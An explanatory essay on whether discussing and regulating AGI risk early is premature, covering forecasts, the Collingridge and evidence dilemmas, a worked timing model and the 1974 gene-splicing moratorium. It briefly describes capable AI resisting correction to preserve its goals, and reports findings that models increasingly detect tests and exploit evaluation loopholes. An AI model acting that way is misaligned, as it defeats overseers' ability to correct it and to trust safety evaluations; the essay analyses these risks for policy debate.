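# Discussing AGI Risk Early: Who Should Do It and What It Does to Policy

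## What the question is and where it stands in late 2026

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. People began to warn about it long before anyone could build it, and critics have regularly objected that the warnings came too soon. Supporters of early discussion want expert bodies, governments and the public to discuss the dangers while rules are still easy to shape. Opponents expect discussion so far ahead of the technology to produce bad rules or distract from harms that AI already causes.

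Definitions of AGI vary, and the differences can move a forecast by decades. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) defines it as human-level intelligence "in a wide variety of cognitive tasks". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the policy research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted and people checked, defines it as a system that performs most economically valuable work at human level or better. The study also reports a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116, though the two sound like nearly the same event. AGI was once a trigger in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, but in September 2026 the company's president, Greg Brockman, called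 it a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", as quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. AGI risk is the possibility that AGI or superintelligence causes a catastrophe because people lose control of it, someone misuses it, or it concentrates power in a few hands.

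### The basic argument for the risk

Everitt and colleagues begin the loss-of-control argument with an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. If two agents want incompatible things in a shared environment, and one is much more intelligent, that one will usually get its way. Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that essentially any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so designers would have to supply good goals themselves. Acquiring resources, staying in operation, preserving one's goals and improving oneself are useful intermediate aims for almost any final goal. A capable system with slightly wrong goals would therefore have reason to resist correction, and if each improvement made the next one easier, it might soon become more capable than the people trying to correct it.

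Several of these steps can be disputed. Eric Drexler argued that AI development could become superhuman through a collection of specialised tools, with no agent pursuing goals of its own. Bostrom worried that the incentive to make such tools more general would be too strong to resist. Toby Walsh doubted the self-improvement step because a dog will never beat a decent human at chess, however fast it thinks. Everitt and colleagues thought the problem was worth studying even without certainty about any of these steps, just as a city may require earthquake-safe buildings even where earthquakes are unlikely. Misuse or concentrated power would also not require the system to have goals of its own.

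### Who is discussing, and too early for what

"Discussion" covers activities with different consequences. Public debate happens in books, open letters, newspapers and, lately, company projects. In September 2026, for example, Google DeepMind opened an institute to debate AGI (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). Expert assessment is narrower, with specialists gathering and weighing the evidence and publishing a judgement, as in the International AI Safety Report, first published in January 2025. Two updates followed that autumn because, according to Sarma and colleagues, capabilities were moving faster than an annual report could follow. Formal policymaking means hearings, standards, laws and treaties, and its results can be binding.

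These activities overlap in practice. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that publishes scenarios for a general audience, also testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. Still, a person can consistently think that one activity is overdue and another premature, as Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, seems to. The company sponsors a public debate about AGI, but Hassabis told the *Wall Street Journal* in October that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation", as Kanchwala reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

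"Premature" is ambiguous as well. People use it for at least three complaints, which call for different answers.

*People know too little.* Hassabis argues that legislating before people adequately understand the technology almost inevitably produces the wrong rules, according to a Chinese news report by 澎湃新闻, *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). Company leaders who would have to live under the rules often make this complaint, and they have an obvious interest in the answer. But people without that interest can also accept the premise. Everitt and colleagues, who wanted more work on AGI safety, conceded that in 2018 they could "only guess at the technology, algorithms, and structure" involved. Kanchwala finds that Hassabis's position is in tension with a warning he reportedly gave in Dublin a week earlier, of a serious security incident within about two years unless governments and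 companies raise safety standards. The two are compatible if the standards Hassabis has in mind stop short of detailed legislation, but neither report makes clear whether they do.

*Nobody can do anything useful yet.* People can understand a danger fairly well and still have no way to reduce it. This complaint came mostly from researchers who were building AI systems and saw how little those systems could do. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, gave the best-known version in 2015, when he compared the fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Hassabis makes a milder version, telling the *Journal* that raising risks without workable solutions is not enough.

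*The talk itself does harm.* This complaint usually comes from critics of the AI industry, including scholars of language and ethics and people concerned with harms already under way. The linguist Emily Bender, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that "artificial intelligence" has been a marketing term since John McCarthy and colleagues coined it for a grant proposal, and that scientists who speak earnestly of thinking machines exploit their audience's familiarity with science fiction. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects work by researchers who dispute the motives and the scientific standing of claims about AGI. Matthew Butterick, a lawyer who represents plaintiffs suing AI companies over copyright, objects specifically to the scenarios, which *Big AI to humanity* (2026) calls "primarily a vessel for fear" that does nothing to point toward realistic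 policy. Butterick does expect failures of alignment (getting a system to do what its makers intend) to cause AI catastrophes, so the objection is to how people talk about the danger. A common form of the complaint is the distraction claim, that talk of AGI catastrophe draws attention or resources from harms AI causes today.

More capable systems weaken the first two of these complaints, because they give researchers something to study and regulators something to regulate. They do much less to weaken the third, because if a warning about AGI advertises AI companies, it may do so even more effectively when AGI looks close. The people on each side also don't divide neatly by motive. *AI Risks* (2023), an essay on the security writer Bruce Schneier's website, describes factions that include some concerned with business revenue and others with national security, and criticizes them for often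 arguing in coded language without acknowledging the alternatives.

### Chronology

- **1951:** Alan Turing said in a lecture, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, that people should expect machines to take control at some stage.
- **1965:** The statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design still better machines and so cause an "intelligence explosion".
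- **2009:** The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society, convened a panel on the long-term future of AI.
- **2014:** Nick Bostrom published the book *Superintelligence*.
- **2016:** The White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*.
- **2023:** An open letter in March asked AI labs to pause their largest training runs for six months. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.
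- **April 2025:** Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within three years.
- **September 2026:** OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

### From decades to years

The dispute over timing took shape when most experts placed AGI decades away. Everitt and colleagues collected the surveys of that period. Twenty-one attendees at a 2009 conference on AGI gave a median of 2045 for superhuman AGI. The groups that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled a few years later gave medians between 2040 and 2050. Katja Grace and colleagues instead asked when AI would do every task better than human workers. The median answer from 352 researchers who had presented at two leading machine-learning conferences in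 2015 was 2061. Estimates ranged from a few years to never, but the typical expert's estimate supported people who called a hearing or a law premature in 2016.

That support has mostly gone. The median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey than in the 2022 survey. Sarma and colleagues found that by early 2026, the central estimates from prediction markets and from models that project from computing power were in the 2030s, and some credible forecasters, including leaders of the main AI laboratories, expected AGI within one to four years. The shift is more persuasive than any single survey because it appears across several methods. But Sarma and colleagues also point out that the field has no stock of settled forecasts to check its methods against, and that people with similar training still reach very different conclusions from the same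 data.

Some prominent forecasts moved again in the autumn of 2026. The largest jump came on 10 November from the AI Futures Project, in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which a company would choose automated researchers alone over the best human team in the world without AI. Before the update, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028, which is beyond AGI as defined above and close to superintelligence.

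Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. METR judged that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a figure that high by November. They then used several methods to project when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Extending the recent trend in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to investigate, gives one by July or September 2027. Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to the runs that match the 1.7 figure, gives a median of February 2027.

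The agreement among these methods is weaker support than it looks, because they rely on overlapping evidence, much of it about one company. METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold, and if it were near 1.3-fold, much of the surprise would disappear. Lifland and colleagues say that they published in a hurry, that the modelling may contain errors (though they doubt these would change the main conclusions), and that they have not worked out why their earlier model missed. The group's view had been fairly steady until then. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace their scenario had predicted, a figure they later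 raised to about 75%.

Other forecasters reach similar conclusions by simpler methods. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has for many years given AGI roughly a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, and he stood by that forecast in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Legg defines AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive things people can typically do. Hassabis sets a higher bar, a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and proposes testing whether a system trained only on what people knew by 1911 can derive general relativity. In April 2026 Hassabis thought AGI was very likely within five years; by October his estimate was two to three years, or roughly 2028 to 2029. Kanchwala notes that news outlets disagree about the earlier figures, so it is uncertain exactly how his estimate changed.

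Company leaders have reasons to say that their product will soon be momentous, but their recent forecasts have been only a little too optimistic. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that what company leaders expected in six months tended to take between six and eighteen. AI experts underestimated progress, and expert forecasters of world events and the general public underestimated it most. If the same stretch applied to Hassabis's two to three years, AGI could be two to nine years away. This is only a rough guide, because Todd's rule comes from much shorter forecasts, but even nine years would be well before the mid-century dates of the old surveys.

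OpenAI's announcement that the AGI era had begun triggered no legal consequences. The US government's review of new models before release was voluntary, and Europe had no pre-release check, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*.

### The case that institutions set the pace

On the same day as the AI Futures Project's update, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation based on a different view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of that transformation more than progress in capabilities will. Two of them had already stated this view in 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, where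 "normal" technologies include electricity and the internet.

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks, so a large increase in candidate drugs would not produce a similar increase in cures. They propose starting with this delay and asking whether trials could be faster, for instance through testing by computer simulation. They criticise both people who want to keep existing institutions as they are and people who think superintelligence will remove every such obstacle.

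Much of this is compatible with the short forecasts. An AI company could automate its own research in 2027, and the rest of the world could still take decades to reorganise around the results. The direct disagreement is over whether AI can automate AI research. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended tasks, and they consider research open-ended. When they had frontier AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. This is good evidence about the agents they tested, but weaker evidence about what agents will be able to do by the end of 2027. They plan to repeat the evaluation regularly as models improve.

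The two groups also want to discuss different things. Lifland and colleagues call for the industry to pause or "pace" frontier development, and then for an international agreement. Kapoor and colleagues think that critics who concentrate on slowing AI down share the industry's mistake of assuming that capability determines everything. They would put more effort into reforming institutions and into resilience, society's ability to withstand harm from AI systems that will be widely available anyway. That work deserves attention now even if AGI is further off than Hassabis or Legg expects.

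## The case for starting early and the case for waiting

People argued about when to control a new technology long before AGI looked close. Most of them start from *The Social Control of Technology*, a 1980 book by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. Collingridge reasoned that to avoid a technology's harms, people must both know what the harms will be and be able to change the technology, which they rarely manage at the same time. This problem is called the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, the technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to justify changing it. By the time the effects are plain, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Evgeny Morozov's *The Collingridge Dilemma*, published by Edge, quotes Collingridge's best-known sentence, which begins "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

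In *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, Croy (1996) recounts Collingridge's own example, the car. In 1908 it was easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Decades later the problems were obvious, but changing the car by then meant changing many other things.

Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that many people who cite the dilemma stop there, even though Collingridge proposed a way out. He gave up on prediction and advised people to prefer "corrigible" decisions, where they can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and fix it before it does much damage. In practice this meant keeping several technical options open and avoiding projects with long lead times and heavy fixed costs, such as nuclear power stations. It also meant treating debate about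 a technology as a continuing process. Collingridge didn't trust experts to run that debate alone, because he thought they tended to be too optimistic and to serve the large organisations that commissioned their work.

Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and nobody can tell how much to spend on it without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. In 1908 nobody could have budgeted for monitoring air pollution from cars, because nobody knew to look for it. So Collingridge still needs some of the prediction he gave up on. Croy thinks some prediction is usually possible. Few technologies are as new as the car was in 1908, and anyone considering the electric car in 1990 could foresee a good deal. There is often a long period when people can predict some things and it is not yet too late to act on them. Croy would use that period to pursue a variety of approaches, including some that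 are easy to reverse.

AI in late 2026 seems to be in that middle period. But Collingridge's remedy, trial and error, works only if people notice the error and can still act on it. If the loss-of-control argument is right, the worst mistake with AGI might be one that nobody can correct, so anyone who accepts the argument can't treat waiting as the flexible choice. Someone who rejects it can treat AGI much like other technologies, and then Collingridge's advice favours cheap measures that governments can easily undo.

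### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, describes a newer version of the problem, which it calls the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities can advance suddenly, before researchers have much evidence about the risks. If governments act on thin evidence, their measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, society may be unprepared, or it may be too late to reduce the risk at all.

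A year later, in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) described the downside of acting early in stronger terms, warning that early measures might be "even harmful" and that governments might entrench ineffective ones. This is a worry about path dependence, the tendency of early choices to limit later ones. It is also relevant to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which adopted the same dilemma.

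Collingridge's problem gets worse because society slowly builds itself around a technology. The evidence dilemma is more about speed, since researchers need time to collect evidence about systems that keep changing. The 2025 edition had this problem. Its contributors finished writing on 5 December 2024, and before it came out in January, OpenAI announced results from a new model, o3, including a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that Bengio had until recently thought out of reach. Bengio had to add a note at the front saying that AI had become more capable since the experts wrote their risk assessments.

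One partial solution is to agree now on a rule that takes effect when the evidence arrives. Bengio describes two types that companies and governments are developing. One triggers specific safeguards when there is new evidence of a risk, and the other requires developers to supply evidence of safety before releasing a model. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated documents describing how they would manage risks as their models became more capable, though most such efforts remain voluntary.

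These rules depend on tests that have become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues found that it had become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go undetected. A rule that takes effect only after a bad test result is not much use if the model behaves differently when it detects the test. This weakens the argument that governments can safely wait for a warning, but it's also a problem for anyone writing such a rule today.

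Another reply is that predictions can prompt people to look for evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes a passage saying that early researchers on global warming and the ozone layer predicted damage before anyone had detected it, and that their predictions led people to check. Governments can likewise adopt policies that help people find and study risks, which can produce the knowledge that other policies need. For example, a duty to report incidents could be worth having even if nobody yet knows what to do about the incidents, and a government could easily repeal it if it proved useless. The paper also mentions a tobacco company's campaign to deny urgency and delay action on public health. That history is a good reason to ask who is calling for more evidence, but it doesn't show that any particular call is a delaying tactic.

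### "Way too early"

In 2015 Andrew McAfee, co-author of *The Second Machine Age*, wrote on Twitter that it was "way too early for explicit AI policy". The same year Hassabis told the BBC that it was "much too early to think about regulation". Brundage and Bryson (2016) argued against both remarks in *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence*. McAfee's tweet also recommended the website of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, so he seems to have thought it was too early for policy but not for discussion.

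Brundage and Bryson found two reasons behind such remarks: AI was still immature, and misguided policy could hold back a useful technology. They answered that AI already affected billions of people through search engines, maps and phones, and that policy is much broader than restriction. Policy also includes research funding, technical standards, education and liability law, any of which can speed up a technology or redirect it. They added that the United States already had an AI policy, though it was patchy and largely unplanned. The military had sponsored the driverless-car competition that helped start an industry, and federal agencies had rules for drones. Having no AI policy was therefore not an option, and waiting would leave the existing patchwork in place.

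Brundage and Bryson's answer about the breadth of policy is stronger than their answer about maturity. Search engines were a good reason to have policies for search engines in 2016, but they don't show that anyone could have written a useful rule for AGI. Brundage and Bryson didn't try to write one. They said that nobody knew when, or whether, machines would compete with people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and that this was no reason to ignore the possibility. They proposed a federal commission on AI and robotics, extending an idea of the legal scholar Ryan Calo, and an ongoing government-wide study of possible AI futures to look for plans that would work in many of those futures, without favouring one.

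They had a practical reason to begin with expertise. When drivers reported that their Toyotas accelerated on their own, the US Department of Transportation had to bring in NASA to help investigate. An agency that can't examine a car's software will struggle with anything more advanced, and hiring takes time, particularly when industry pays far more. McAfee and Hassabis could have accepted most of this without contradicting themselves, because much of the disagreement was about what "policy" covers. Hassabis still warns against the wrong regulation now that he expects AGI soon, so timing can't be his only objection.

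In 2018, Rachel Lomasky, who works on AI, made a fuller case for waiting in Cato Unbound's *AI May Teach Us Many Lessons… When It Arrives*. She expected general intelligences to exist someday, but thought they were so far away that "it's hard to make out their shape", and she called planning for them a "fool's errand". She also doubted that legislators could plan well. When they had recently questioned Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, they had misunderstood the basics of the company's business.

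Her main example was Eliza, a 1960s chatbot that imitated a therapist. In 1966 a medical journal predicted that a computer could handle several hundred patients an hour. Fifty years later, Lomasky wrote, the apps that did something similar were "little more than toys". But by early 2026 AI companion apps had tens of millions of users, and Bengio and colleagues reported that a small share of them showed signs of greater loneliness and less social contact. Lomasky was wrong about the pace, but the example partly supports her view that people can't predict what form a technology will take, since a law for "real" AI drafted in 2018 might easily have left out companion apps. Her argument also depends on AGI being far away, which fewer experts now believe.

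### Aliens and the burden of proof

The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, compares the risk of dangerous superintelligence with the risk of invasion by hostile aliens. Castro writes in *Policymakers Should Use the SETI Model to Prepare for AI Doomsday Scenarios* that both are hypothetical, unprovable and potentially catastrophic, yet fear of aliens does not paralyse policy on radio signals or national defence. He objects to proposals for international bodies modelled on the climate change panel or the nuclear energy agency. He says they put "the cart before the horse" because they would manage AGI safety before anyone knows whether AGI is possible.

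He models his alternative on the SETI Institute, founded in 1984 to search for intelligent life beyond Earth. A similar institute for AGI would seek agreement on what counts as a sign of AGI, develop tests for it, and work out what researchers should do if they find it. Laboratories would cooperate voluntarily, and whistleblowers could report results that a laboratory had hidden.

An obvious weakness of the comparison with aliens is that people are trying to build AGI. AI developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, and some say they are aiming for AGI. The institute is a better idea than the analogy, because an agreed test would have given outsiders a way to check OpenAI's announcement of the AGI era in September 2026. But waiting for an institute to report AGI's arrival would leave very little time to respond.

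That delay is central to Bengio's 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, which doesn't mention Castro but answers similar arguments. Bengio points out that nobody knows when AGI will arrive, while laws, regulators and treaties take years or even decades to set up. He adds that before ChatGPT, most AI researchers, himself included, had expected its abilities to be decades away. Because there is a plausible case for danger and the possible losses include human extinction, he thinks people need very strong evidence before they conclude that there is nothing to worry about. In his view, most of the reassuring arguments he has heard fall far short of that.

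Critics sometimes compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the loss from wrongly disbelieving would be infinite. If a possible loss is infinite, even a vanishingly small chance of it seems to justify almost any action. Bengio replies that the probabilities here are not tiny. In a survey published in December 2023, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of AI causing harm on the scale of extinction. Ordinary decision theory can also recommend precautions against finite losses. Bengio concedes that such probability estimates are subjective and can't determine policy alone, but he thinks experts' intuitions carry information.

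The 5% figure answers the comparison with Pascal because the researchers, though they could be badly wrong, weren't describing a negligible risk. It provides much less support for any particular policy, because the researchers weren't asked how far a policy would lower the risk. Someone could accept the 5%, think that nothing governments do in advance will change it, and reasonably conclude that early lawmaking is pointless. High stakes don't refute this complaint that nobody can do anything useful yet, but they make it worth spending more to find out whether it's true.

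Opponents can also try to shift the burden of proof by asking for strong evidence before anyone slows down a technology that might cure diseases. Bengio answers that a cure for cancer could come a bit later, while extinction or a permanent loss of freedom would cancel the benefits. This argument is persuasive for irreversible catastrophes but less so for smaller harms, where a delay might cause more deaths than it prevents. Bengio thinks rigid regulation would work badly for a technology that changes so fast. He prefers laws that state broad principles and let a regulator adapt, as the US aviation authority does. This partly concedes the point made by people who say that nobody can write the details yet.

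### Waiting until AGI is here

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, takes superintelligence seriously but thinks it's too early to design policies for it. In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, he argues that "it is only after the deployment of AGI" that such policy becomes viable and effective. His political reason is that proposals on the scale of the problem will sound absurd until human-level systems are in wide use and affecting people's lives. His other reason is that nobody can see the path from AGI to superintelligence clearly enough to write informed rules. He thinks the specific proposals people have already made were easy to misinterpret and mostly turned out not to apply.

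Leicht is in effect predicting a policy window, a limited period in which political conditions allow a new rule to pass. His argument depends on that window being reasonably long. He assumes that getting from AGI to superintelligence will take years at least, because of slow deployment, shortages of computing power and the need for further breakthroughs. He says the argument won't suit people who expect a rapid intelligence explosion. The November forecast by Lifland and colleagues, who expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, is close to the case he excludes. On that forecast, the window could last months, which is too short for most legislatures to draft a law from scratch.

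The window may also open at a bad time. Leicht himself expects AGI to put many white-collar workers out of a job, frighten countries that lack access to it, and outpace governments that barely understand it. People make some of their most reckless policy under such conditions. He proposes using the time beforehand to prepare for the effects on jobs, spread access to advanced AI, and improve governments' ability to follow the technology. This fits the claim that the same policies make sense whether or not fears of superintelligence are justified.

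On jobs, however, Leicht argues that being early "matters a great deal", because whoever proposes sound measures before the subject becomes partisan can head off worse ones. It's not obvious why the same wouldn't apply to superintelligence. He could best answer that people know much more about unemployment than about superintelligence, so an early proposal on jobs is likelier to be sound. If so, that is an argument against drafting detailed rules early, but not against discussing the subject early, and someone would still need to have a few options ready when policymakers were ready to act.

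### Which work keeps its value

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord examines when to work on existential risks of all kinds, meaning those that threaten human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. He observes that people are "nearsighted" about time. Someone could spend a decade making self-improving AI safer, then learn that the main danger lay elsewhere or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Other things being equal, it's better to work on a danger when it is close enough to see clearly.

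There are often reasons to start early. If a whole effort is heading the wrong way, it helps to find out soon. Skills, influence and better organisation are useful for longer if people acquire them early. Early work can also lead to more work, since an hour spent recruiting people may produce a hundred hours of work later. And some research has to be done in sequence, so adding more people at the end can't make up for a late start, though Ord was least certain about this effect.

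Ord found it plausible that specific research on a distant risk was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much early as late. These were order-of-magnitude guesses, and he allowed exceptions, such as specialist work that has to come early to find out whether a risk is credible at all. The distinction carries over well to policy. A detailed statute for AGI resembles Ord's specific research and can easily target the wrong problem. Training officials, agreeing on terms and setting up a competent agency resemble his general-purpose resources, which people can redirect when they learn more.

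In 2014 Ord relied on surveys that put human-level AI around 2040 or 2050, which was 25 to 35 years away. In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), he gave a median of 2038 for "transformative" AI, which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median was still 2038 in an interview that Wiblin summarised in August, although he couldn't rule out its arrival within nine months. The definitions differ, but the expected date has hardly moved in twelve years. The time left has shrunk by more than half, so nearsightedness is a weaker reason to wait than it was in 2014.

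Ord puts an 80% chance on transformative AI arriving between three and a hundred years from now, and that range matters more than his median. He thinks the disagreement among well-informed people justifies such a wide spread. He concludes that governments shouldn't pick whichever date suits them, like a mayor who ignores a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year. He also argues that they can't wait for the uncertainty to clear, because it probably won't until the events are upon them, when only the bluntest responses will be left.

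He illustrates the range with Kokotajlo's forecast at the time of when AI would be at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It implied a 28% chance that this would happen during the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later than that. A government that planned only for the most likely term would be unprepared for almost two-thirds of the possibilities. Kokotajlo has since moved his forecast earlier, so these numbers are out of date, but planning for only one term would still be a mistake.

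Ord warns people who already work on AI risk against the opposite error, abandoning all slow projects. A book, for example, takes about five years to have an effect. In March he gave transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so a book would keep roughly 80% of the value it would otherwise have. This assumes that the book stays useful once it's out. Rules about a changing technology often don't stay useful, so the same calculation would often overstate their value.

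### A worked illustration

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a rule for AGI takes five years to prepare and then works for five more, until the technology has changed too much. Suppose also that the chance AGI has arrived is 10% by year 5, 30% by year 10 and 40% by year 15.

If a government starts a one-off effort today, its rule will be ready in year 5 and out of date by year 10. There is a 10% chance that AGI comes before the rule is ready and a 20% chance that it comes while the rule is accurate. In the remaining 70% of cases, which include those where AGI never comes, the rule goes out of date first. If the government waits until year 5 to start, the rule covers years 10 to 15, and the chance that AGI comes while it is accurate is only 10%.

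Now suppose the government sets up a standing body that also needs five years to prepare but then keeps its work current. The body fails only if AGI arrives during those five years.

| Effort | Too late | In time or ready | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off rule, begun today | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| One-off rule, begun in year 5 | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Standing body, begun today | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| Standing body, begun in year 5 | 30% | 70% | 0% |

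Let F(t) be the probability that AGI has arrived by year t. If an effort starts in year s, takes p years to prepare and stays accurate for a years, it is in time with probability F(s + p + a) − F(s + p). A standing body with the same start and preparation time is ready with probability 1 − F(s + p). This probability cannot rise as s gets later, so in this model delay never helps a standing body, whatever one believes about timelines.

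Delay can improve a one-off rule's chance of being in time. If the chances of AGI by years 5, 10 and 15 were 5%, 10% and 40%, a rule begun today would have only a 5% chance of being in time, while one begun in year 5 would have a 30% chance. So a person who expects AGI in ten to fifteen years and thinks of policy as a single law is right to want to wait. Making rules repeatedly gives part of the benefit of a standing body. With the original numbers, a government that starts one rule today and another in year 5 is covered from year 5 to year 15, which gives it a 30% chance of being in time.

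The model leaves out the cost of upkeep, which weakens the case for a standing body. With these numbers, there is a 60% chance that AGI will not have arrived by year 15, and the government would have paid for staff and revisions until then. The model also counts a body as useful merely because its work is current. Brundage and Bryson cite a discouraging precedent from the Human Genome Project, whose accompanying research on ethical, legal and social questions is widely thought to have affected neither policy nor the science.

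The table also counts a stale rule only as wasted effort, but an outdated law can do harm by blocking useful products or giving false reassurance. The one-off rule begun today goes stale in 70% of cases and works in 20%, so it does more harm than good on average if a stale rule does more than about two-sevenths as much damage as a timely rule does good.

Finally, it leaves out learning. A government that starts in year 5 will know more about the technology, and if that made its one-off rule twice as valuable, the two starting dates would be equally valuable. A standing body that starts today can learn the same things over those five years if its members are willing to discard early work that turns out to be wrong.

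## What early warnings did to policy on gene splicing and nanotechnology

In 1974 a group of biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain gene-splicing experiments until they knew more about the danger, and official rules followed within two years. In 1986 an engineer warned of microscopic machines that might copy themselves without limit and consume the living world. His warning mostly led to science fiction until 2003, when Congress put a question about such machines into a law. People who argue about AGI still often treat the biologists' meeting at Asilomar in California as a model, and cite the engineer's warning as a reason not to frighten the public about distant dangers. The AAAI panel of 2009 met at the same Asilomar site.

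### The moratorium of 1974

Gene splicing, or recombinant DNA, means joining DNA from one organism to DNA from another. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to splice genes into a monkey virus called SV40 and put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters, and nobody knew whether it could cause cancer in people. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, called Berg to object. According to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025), Berg dismissed the worry at first, but after talking to colleagues he abandoned that part of the plan within months.

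Splicing soon became much easier, because researchers found an enzyme that left cut DNA with "sticky" ends. At a conference in June 1973, when scientists heard what the enzyme could do, one called out "Now we can combine any DNA", according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, during most of the controversy. The scientists who were still at the conference on the last morning voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the academy put Berg in charge.

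Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues published their answer, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, in *Science* in July 1974. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria an antibiotic resistance or an ability to make toxins that they did not already have. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that could copy itself. They also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen.

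The warning was early in that nobody had yet come to harm, but several groups were already planning such experiments. The request was specific enough for people to know whether they were complying. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama, for example, was already running experiments of the first kind and pledged to stop them.

### Who was at Asilomar

The international meeting took place at the Asilomar conference centre from 24 to 27 February 1975. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, records 155 participants, of whom 83 came from American research, government and industrial institutions, 51 from similar institutions abroad and 21 from the news media. The organisers invited people chosen by the session chairmen, people who were doing or considering the research, and experts who could help assess the hazards. They said they limited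 attendance partly to get "the most frank and searching analysis" of the risks. Journalists could come if they published nothing until the meeting ended. A few lawyers also spoke, warning the scientists that government would insist on having a say.

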